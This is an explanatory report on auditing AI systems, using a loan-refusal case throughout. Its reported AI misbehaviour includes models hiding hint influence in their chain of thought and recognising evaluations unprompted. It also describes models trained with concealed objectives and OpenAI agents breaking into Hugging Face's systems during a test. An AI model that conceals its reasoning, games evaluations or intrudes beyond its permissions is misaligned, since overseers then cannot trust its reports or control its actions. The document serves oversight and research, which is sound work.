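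The GDPR separately entitles people to see the data a company holds about them. For the loan applicant, this may be the quickest way to find the mistake, because it would reveal the income of €1,150 without any explanation of the model.

The EU's AI Act adds another right. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, Article 86 covers decisions that rely on most kinds of high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects. People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system, in this case the bank, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

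Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant even if an employee signed the refusal. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may add little to the GDPR in practice. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Neither Article 86 nor the judgment specifies a method or a baseline, so two banks could both comply and still give the same applicant different reasons.

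### What an explanation interface should show

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting explanations, and fill it in for an imaginary credit model in a single paragraph. Their example gives the method, the 1,000 records used as a baseline, and a warning that income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated. Together with the evidence on disagreement and manipulation, it suggests what the bank's interface should contain. If version 4.2 is a tree ensemble, the entries for the refused loan might be:

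| Item | Entry | Reason to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and inputs | Score 540, minimum 600, version 4.2; income €1,150 a month, debts €640, 31 months in job | The applicant can spot a wrong figure |
| Method | TreeSHAP, with unknown inputs filled in from all baseline applicants | Another method may rank the reasons differently |
| Baseline | 1,000 past applicants, chosen before the decision | Another comparison group can reverse the order |
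| Stability | No sampling error; top reasons unchanged when the bank groups incomes into bands | Exact amounts may depend on data preparation |
| Known limits | Income and debts are correlated; the values are not advice on what to change | Readers often mistake the values for causes |
| Counterfactual | Approval at an income of €1,500 or more, with the other inputs unchanged | The applicant can compare it with her own circumstances |

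For LIME or KernelSHAP, the stability entry should give the range of values over repeated runs. For LIME, it should also show how well the linear model fits. The bank should choose one method and baseline for all applicants in advance and record them in the log, so that it can't pick the most convenient explanation after a complaint.

The applicant needs only the inputs, the main reasons and the counterfactual on the first screen. A developer needs the full set of values and a way to change one input at a time. An auditor needs those too, for every applicant, plus the actual decisions and enough access to recalculate the explanations independently. But the values explain only how the model scored €1,150, not why the agent read a fortnightly payslip as a monthly one.

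## Explaining the behaviour of language models

The scoring model has only a few inputs, so Shapley values can give each one a share of the score. But the agent's language model reads thousands of tokens and combines them through billions of weights. To find out why the model treated €1,150 as a monthly income, an auditor can read what it wrote while it worked, examine its internal calculations, or change the payslip and see whether the answer changes.

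### What the model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the loan case, the model might write that the payslip shows €1,150 and that debts of €640 are more than half of the applicant's monthly income. The chain of thought is a faithful explanation only if it matches the process that produced the output.

Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) does this with multiple-choice questions. The model answers each question twice, first normally and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a judge checks whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers where it does,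 so if hints change 40 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in ten of them, the rate is 25%.

When a hint in the prompt changes a reasoning model's answer, the model's written reasoning often doesn't mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Those models are now old, and later results vary widely. Young tested 12 models on 498 questions with six types of hint, which changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. The models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that said the model had given the same answer before.

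The percentages also depend on the judge. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases overall, while a combination of keyword rules and three other models found one in 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and first under the combined method. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's main figure was 74.8%, almost twice the 2025 result, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a published faithfulness rate as a fixed property of a model.

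Young also used a rougher keyword count to compare the reasoning with the final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The applicant's letter is a final answer, so an auditor who has only the letter may miss something the model wrote in its reasoning.

### What counts as faithful

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

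- **Causal relevance:** changing a step, for example to its opposite, should affect the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion should come from the written steps and not from something else, with the steps added as a justification.
- **Completeness:** the text should include every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness:** the steps should follow correct standards, such as logic or the law.

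The last condition, soundness, doesn't suit an audit. If the agent reasoned badly, the auditor wants an accurate account of the bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly, but they still include it among the conditions they consider jointly necessary.

One paper argues that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model unless someone checks it by other means, and that researchers often skip the check. In a sample of 1,000 papers on chain of thought, classified by a language model, 21.7% relied on the written reasoning as an account of how the model worked or as evidence of safety. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

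Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a model's written reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any short account of a large calculation has to omit things. For some models, more than half of the reasoning texts labelled unfaithful were faithful by other tests. A hint can also affect the answer by changing the written steps, even if they never mention it. When the models could use more computation, they mentioned up to 90% of hints in some settings.

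This is a good reason not to call every omission a deception, but it helps an auditor less. The bank's log contains only the text from that morning, so it still lacks a cause that the model might have mentioned with a larger budget.

### Reasoning that has to be written down

A language model produces each token in one pass through its layers. A calculation too long for one pass has to continue in the written text, where people can read it. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this limits what a model can hide, but they tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026).

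Their simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. Their complex hint gave a rule, such as a piece of modular arithmetic, that the model had to work through to get the wrong answer. They used only questions that each model answered correctly at least half the time without a hint. They measured how often the model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose that wrong answer anyway.

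With simple hints, the result ranged across models from 3 percentage points to 38, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's result fell to 5 points, and most models were close to zero. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, although it received a different kind of puzzle from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always mentioned them in its reasoning.

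The test can't show whether the models couldn't solve the complex hints or became less inclined to use them when they had to write out the solution. Nobody had told the models to hide anything, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that training that penalises suspicious reasoning might make them less open. Training already seems to affect openness. In OLMo 3, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, concealment was lowest after the model had learned from example answers. It rose after the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, and by then the model often constructed its own justification for the hinted answer.

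These results support reading the chain of thought to look for elaborate misconduct, such as a plan to get round the bank's approval rules. But a model can mistake a fortnightly payslip for a monthly one with hardly any calculation, so its chain of thought may contain the wrong income without showing where it came from.

### What the activations show

As a language model reads, each layer turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, known as activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents ideas as combinations of many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to break the list down into parts that people can interpret. In a common form:

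f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

- x is the list of activations for one token.
- f is a much longer list of feature strengths. ReLU turns negative values into zero.
- x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the features.
- W, V, b and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns.
- The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. λ sets the balance between them.

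After training, only a few features are active for any token. If feature 812 has a strength of 3, feature 4,015 has a strength of 1 and the rest are zero, then x̂ is three times the pattern for feature 812, plus the pattern for feature 4,015, plus the constant c. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts where it is most active, and a person or a language model describes what those texts have in common.

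An auditor might find a feature labelled "monthly salary" active on the applicant's payslip. That would suggest how the model read the payslip, but the label may be wrong, and the autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. A feature can also be active without affecting the answer.

### Tracing the steps to an answer

Attribution graphs address this last problem by estimating how features affect each other. They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of part of a layer from its input. A transcoder therefore imitates a step in the calculation instead of describing its result. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds and tests a graph in this order:

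1. It runs the prompt and records which transcoder features are active. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce becomes an "error node".
2. It calculates the direct effect of each input token, feature and error node on later features and on the possible next tokens. A feature with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to another feature adds 1 to it.
3. It displays the result as a network, in which a researcher can group related features and follow the strongest links from the prompt to the answer.
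4. The researcher changes a feature, for instance by setting it to zero, and checks whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts.

Barez and colleagues describe two graphs from earlier work on Claude models that contradicted the model's written account of its reasoning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while others did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying digits. In the other case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

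Each graph covers one prompt, and its error nodes are gaps in the explanation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that graphs "partially" reveal a model's steps. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead trace concepts through the layers at each token of the written reasoning. They train a classifier on these traces to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

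### Putting activations into words

Feature lists and graphs take experts a long time to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The first copy receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. Reconstructions from the descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

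Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. In another case, the model reported the right answer instead of a calculator's wrong result, apparently because it had already computed the answer itself. An auditor would want to know whether the bank's agent similarly replaced a score it was given with its own.

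The team also looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested in writing. The rate was 4% in a sample of real coding sessions. These figures are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test.

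The descriptions can contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, they may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. They therefore confirmed their conclusions by other means, such as editing prompts or inspecting training data.

### Open tools and the models they cover

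Anyone can try these methods on Neuronpedia, an open-source website where users can search features, build attribution graphs, read natural-language descriptions of activations and change a feature to see the effect. The site listed about 40 models in October 2026, all with published weights. The library that builds its attribution graphs needs transcoders for each model. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists open transcoders for two much smaller models.

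Google DeepMind publishes ready-made features for its own open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3. Researchers who want to read or change activations directly can use NNsight, a Python package. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs NNsight code on models too large for researchers to host themselves, and is free for them to use, according to NDIF's *Get Started*.

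| Tool | What it provides | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Features, graphs and descriptions in a browser or through an API | About 40, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| circuit-tracer | Attribution graphs | Open models with transcoders, including Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders | Gemma 3 at 270 million and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |
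| NNsight with NDIF | Direct access to activations | Hosted models such as Llama 3.1 up to 405 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1 models and gpt-oss-20B |

Coverage depends on a few teams and individuals. On Neuronpedia, the sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 come from one researcher, David Chanin. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the Google DeepMind team behind the release has given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

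The table contains no Claude or Gemini model, and the only OpenAI models are ones whose weights the company has released. Commercial services return text without the activations that outsiders would need to train an autoencoder. If the bank rents a closed model, only the provider could build a graph of the misread payslip. With an open model, the auditor may be able to build one, although features trained on the original may fit a compressed or modified copy less well.

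### Changing the prompt

The auditor can also test an explanation without access to the model's internals. If the agent misread the payslip because "fortnightly" was in small print, enlarging the word should reduce the errors. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates such experiments. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, flags unexpected behaviour, and has an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause.

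In one investigation, a short program contained a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", and Gemma 3 27B described the function's range incorrectly in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses. The original names apparently led the model to assume a range without following the arithmetic. An investigation like this costs roughly $1 to $2.

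A mistake that occurs in only eight of 1,000 responses usually won't appear in a sample of 30, so CHIVE works best for behaviour that is common with one wording and rare with another.

Karvonen and colleagues also used these experiments to test three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, natural-language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour, and did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

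The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. Natural-language descriptions explicitly stated that link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The predictor could not change activations, so the experiment provides little evidence about the tests that researchers run with attribution graphs. It also covered only behaviour that a prompt edit can explain.

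### Automated auditing agents

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for problems that nobody has noticed. The user writes a scenario, called a seed instruction, and an auditor model turns it into a conversation with the model under test (the target). According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, invent tools and their results, and go back to an earlier point to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, and people can read the worst cases.

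A seed for the bank might ask the auditor model to play an applicant who questions a refusal, and to simulate a scoring service that returns an error instead of a score. The auditor would invent the payslips and the error message. The judge would check whether the target reported the fault or made up a reason for refusing. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seeds, but someone auditing a lender would need to write some for lending.

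Artificial details can reveal to the target that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. The third version of Petri has an add-on, Dish, which uses the system prompt and surrounding software from real use. This version also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs so that its development is independent of any AI company.

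### Searching for planted behaviour

If an audit finds nothing wrong, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting a behaviour and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. It learned about these errors from documents describing an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal why. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective.

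Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI agents a similar task. Agents with natural-language autoencoders could identify the objective without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But when agents could search only the early training data, which included the invented study, they did well without either tool, often by searching for "reward model".

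Comparing tools requires more than one planted objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden loyalty to Russia's interests, each in four versions. They trained two versions on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. Within each pair, they trained one version more strongly than the other against confessing.

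An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
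| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reading Petri transcripts from general-purpose seeds | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many different prompts, runs them all and returns the results to the investigator. Methods that use a helper do not need access to activations, and they beat every tool that does. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but lowered it on models with the stronger concealment training. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

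Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. The agent never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available without a helper. For one model that cheated on programming tests, sparse autoencoders detected features for programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Some agents followed false leads from Petri's transcripts. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, which is small and no longer new, might use the same evidence better.

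The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in 61 small models, such as steering conversations about food towards Italian dishes. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each habit about equally often. Tools for reading activations still found the habits far more easily in some models than in others. The habits were often harder to find when the model had learned them during its normal training, which is closer to how real faults arise. Tests on models with a behaviour added afterwards may therefore overstate how well the tools work on ordinary models.

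### Relying on these tools in an audit

The investigation of the Russian replies is the best argument for using these tools now. A description of the activations led Anthropic's team to faulty training data. Such descriptions are sometimes false, but that didn't matter here because the team could inspect the data directly. Petri and prompt edits also produce transcripts that others can read and experiments they can repeat. Karvonen and colleagues are less impressed by the published successes of natural-language autoencoders, and argue that Claude Opus could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour. Even so, a tool can save an auditor time by suggesting the right cause sooner.

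An audit opinion states that a system meets a standard, so readers need to know roughly how often such opinions are wrong. On AuditBench, the best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, even with ten guesses. Every test model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. Until somebody measures both error rates on realistic models, a clean result from these tools can't support a claim that a model has no hidden tendencies.

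For the bank, an auditor could rerun the agent on a thousand payslips, varying how they show the pay period, and report how the error rate changes. The results would support a finding about fortnightly pay, regardless of the agent's stated reasoning, but not an assurance that the agent reads other documents correctly or treats every district alike.

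## How much access outside auditors need

An auditor can test the bank's agent on a thousand payslips just by uploading files and reading the answers. Tracing how the language model processed one payslip requires access to the model's activations, and finding out who approved version 4.2 requires access to the bank's documents or staff. Few companies will give auditors full access, so an auditor needs to know which kinds of access a question requires.

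### From answers to staff

| Access to | What the auditor can do | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Test the system with chosen inputs | Submit paired applications and compare the refusals |
| Probabilities | See how close the model came to another answer | Find that it gave "monthly" 60% and "fortnightly" 40% |
| Activations | Use features, attribution graphs and lie detectors | Check whether the model registered the word "fortnightly" |
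| Weights | Rerun, change or retrain the model without the company's help | Run version 4.2 on the logged figures |
| Training data | Search the data, or retrain without part of them | Examine past loans in the applicant's district |
| Logs | Find out what the system did in real cases | Find the income of €1,150 |
| Documents | Read about tests, approvals and known faults | Learn who approved version 4.2, and why |
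| Staff | Ask what the records mean and what nobody wrote down | Ask whether anyone had noticed trouble with payslips |

With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the activations and weights. The first four levels build on each other, since anyone with the weights can compute the other three. The remaining levels are separate, so an auditor who had the complete language model without its logs could study how it processes payslips in general, but not what it did with this applicant's payslip.

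More access can also save work. Suppose the model misreads a fortnightly payslip in eight runs out of 1,000. An auditor who sees only outputs would need 125 runs on average to find the error once. If the error depends on a single word and the auditor can see probabilities, one run may show that the model gave the wrong word a 0.8% chance.

### Why companies limit access

Even the lowest levels carry risks for a company. Suppose version 4.2 were a logistic regression with three inputs. Its formula would contain four unknown numbers:

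log-odds of repayment = w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × debts + w₃ × months in job

Each exact probability gives an auditor one equation, so four well-chosen test applicants are enough to copy the whole model. A rival bank could use the copy instead of collecting years of loan records, and a dishonest broker could work out which figures to falsify.

Large language models are much harder to copy, but ordinary query access still reveals a lot about them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which people used it to infer characteristics of a commercial model, extract text from its training data, train another model on its answers, and bypass its safeguards.

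A leak of the weights would be more serious, because a company can't recall copied files. A thief could use the model without paying to train it, and could retrain it to remove its safeguards. Logs and training data contain other customers' payslips and bank statements, which the bank has a legal duty to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive.

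Attackers can also target the auditors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had a key to public models stolen in 2026, and attackers later probed its systems, according to METR's *Updates*. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Still, a company that gives outside auditors access depends on the security of every organisation it lets in.

These are strong reasons not to publish weights or hand out copies of logs, but weaker reasons to stop a few people from inspecting the material on the company's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. It suggests showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system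 could summarise anything too sensitive even for that, but the auditor would have to trust the summary.

### What access is worth in different audits

Auditors also need data, in the form of answers from the system, and computing power to analyse them. Goyal and colleagues measured how access, data and computing power work together. They simulated audits by training a small neural network, called a probe, to reach a verdict from what an auditor would see, then scored it on new cases. They varied the level of access, the number of queries and the size of the probe, and ran each combination 64 times. If two combinations score equally well, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another.

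The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 70% of applicants from one district and 55% from another, the gap is 0.15. The team used synthetic data to train 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes, and the probe estimated each gap using 4 to 100 queries. When the probe was reasonably large, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

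The gap in approval rates depends only on the model's outputs, and the auditor's main difficulty in measuring it is chance variation in small samples. With 50 applicants from each group and approval rates near one half, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, which would hide a gap of 0.05. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error falls to 0.01. A regulator checking the bank for bias between districts should therefore ask for thousands of test decisions before it asks for the scoring model's internals.

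The second audit checked whether the answers were honest. A dishonest bank could accept an auditor's test application, run a different one through the model, and return that result. In the simulation, the developer substituted the most similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe had to detect such answers from 1,500 small classifiers, including some that were not used to train it.

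Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.50. With only the yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

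That comes to about 0.69, which is still far from reliable. The probe did better with more queries, up to about 100 per model. The first hidden layer probably retains some of the application's original figures, which a plausible refusal does not, so it can expose a mismatch. But the bank would also supply the activations, and could fake them with more effort.

For the third audit, the team used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes with instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model followed such an instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction. Its average AUROC depended on both data and access:

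| Transcripts | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

One hidden layer was therefore worth more than thirty times as much data. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. However, with only the text of the replies, the probe reached 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where more data could make up for the missing layers. A law requiring the same access to every model might demand more than an auditor needs from one company and too little from another.

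The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on others, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 and 0.47, when the prospect of harm led the model to choose a different answer than usual.

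Training the probes on more transcripts often lowered their scores on new lies. They may have partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Nobody told the bank's agent to deceive the applicant, so if its letter gives a false reason, a probe trained this way could easily miss it.

The classifiers in the first two audits had five inputs and three hidden layers, so the exact figures won't carry over to a bank's system. The reasons behind them probably will, because the word "refused" contains little information about what produced it in a model of any size. Real auditors could do better than the probes by choosing each query based on earlier answers, or worse because they won't have a thousand labelled examples of a bank cheating. The charts in the study show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the results look better than they are.

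The simulations also cover access only up to activations. An auditor with the weights of version 4.2 could catch a substituted answer by running the application again. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending the method to weights, training data, documents and logs. For now, they recommend that auditing rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit.

### Four levels of assurance

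Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditors relied on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. An AAL-1 audit, the best that current practice offers, covers a particular system over a limited period, and the auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, the auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company.

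Auditors rely on fewer assumptions at each higher level. At AAL-4, they verify continuously and can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

A high level of technical access doesn't guarantee a high level of assurance. An auditor might have all the weights of the bank's language model but still have to trust the bank if the bank chose which logs to show. Assurance is also temporary. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, so an audit of version 4.2 would not cover version 4.3.

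Outsiders have usually tested AI models only in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is too late. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that pre-release testing could not have caught the causes of a break-in at Hugging Face in 2026, because those causes arose much earlier in development.

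### Three investigators at OpenAI

In that incident, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues report that only one outside investigation followed. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay them, but gave them free use of its models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

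On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they had collaborated or concealed their actions. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

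The evidence improved over three visits. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected by keyword. The investigators reported that the data were incomplete, and by the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

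An auditor could do something similar at the bank by drawing 100 refusal letters at random from the mail service's records and asking for the trace behind each. If the bank produced all 100 traces, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all refusal letters lacked one.

METR lists several other limits. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, so they couldn't test how different instructions would have changed its behaviour. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running on another OpenAI model. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

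Even this required a lot of computing power. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits. Few newsrooms or university groups could afford that, so the same transcripts would have been much less useful to them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but the investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. Their private version quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

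They also acknowledge that they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by the conclusions. Any auditor who depends on a company's goodwill for access is likely to feel the same pressure. For serious incidents, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

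### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome such evaluators. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions.

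Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's earlier terms were much more restrictive. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report as a source. They could assess its reasoning but had little means of checking the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

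Auditors who work inside a company can find faults that would be hard to find from outside. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring system and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. A METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI and reported similar results in October.

But the public may not see what the evaluators see. When a company redacts evidence, even for a good reason such as protecting trade secrets, readers largely have to trust the evaluators about the conclusions based on it.

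METR tries to help readers judge such cuts with a short statement on each report about whether the company removed anything important. The statement depends on METR's judgement. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies removed interesting details that supported key claims, but METR did not consider them important enough to qualify the statement. When Anthropic showed METR the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

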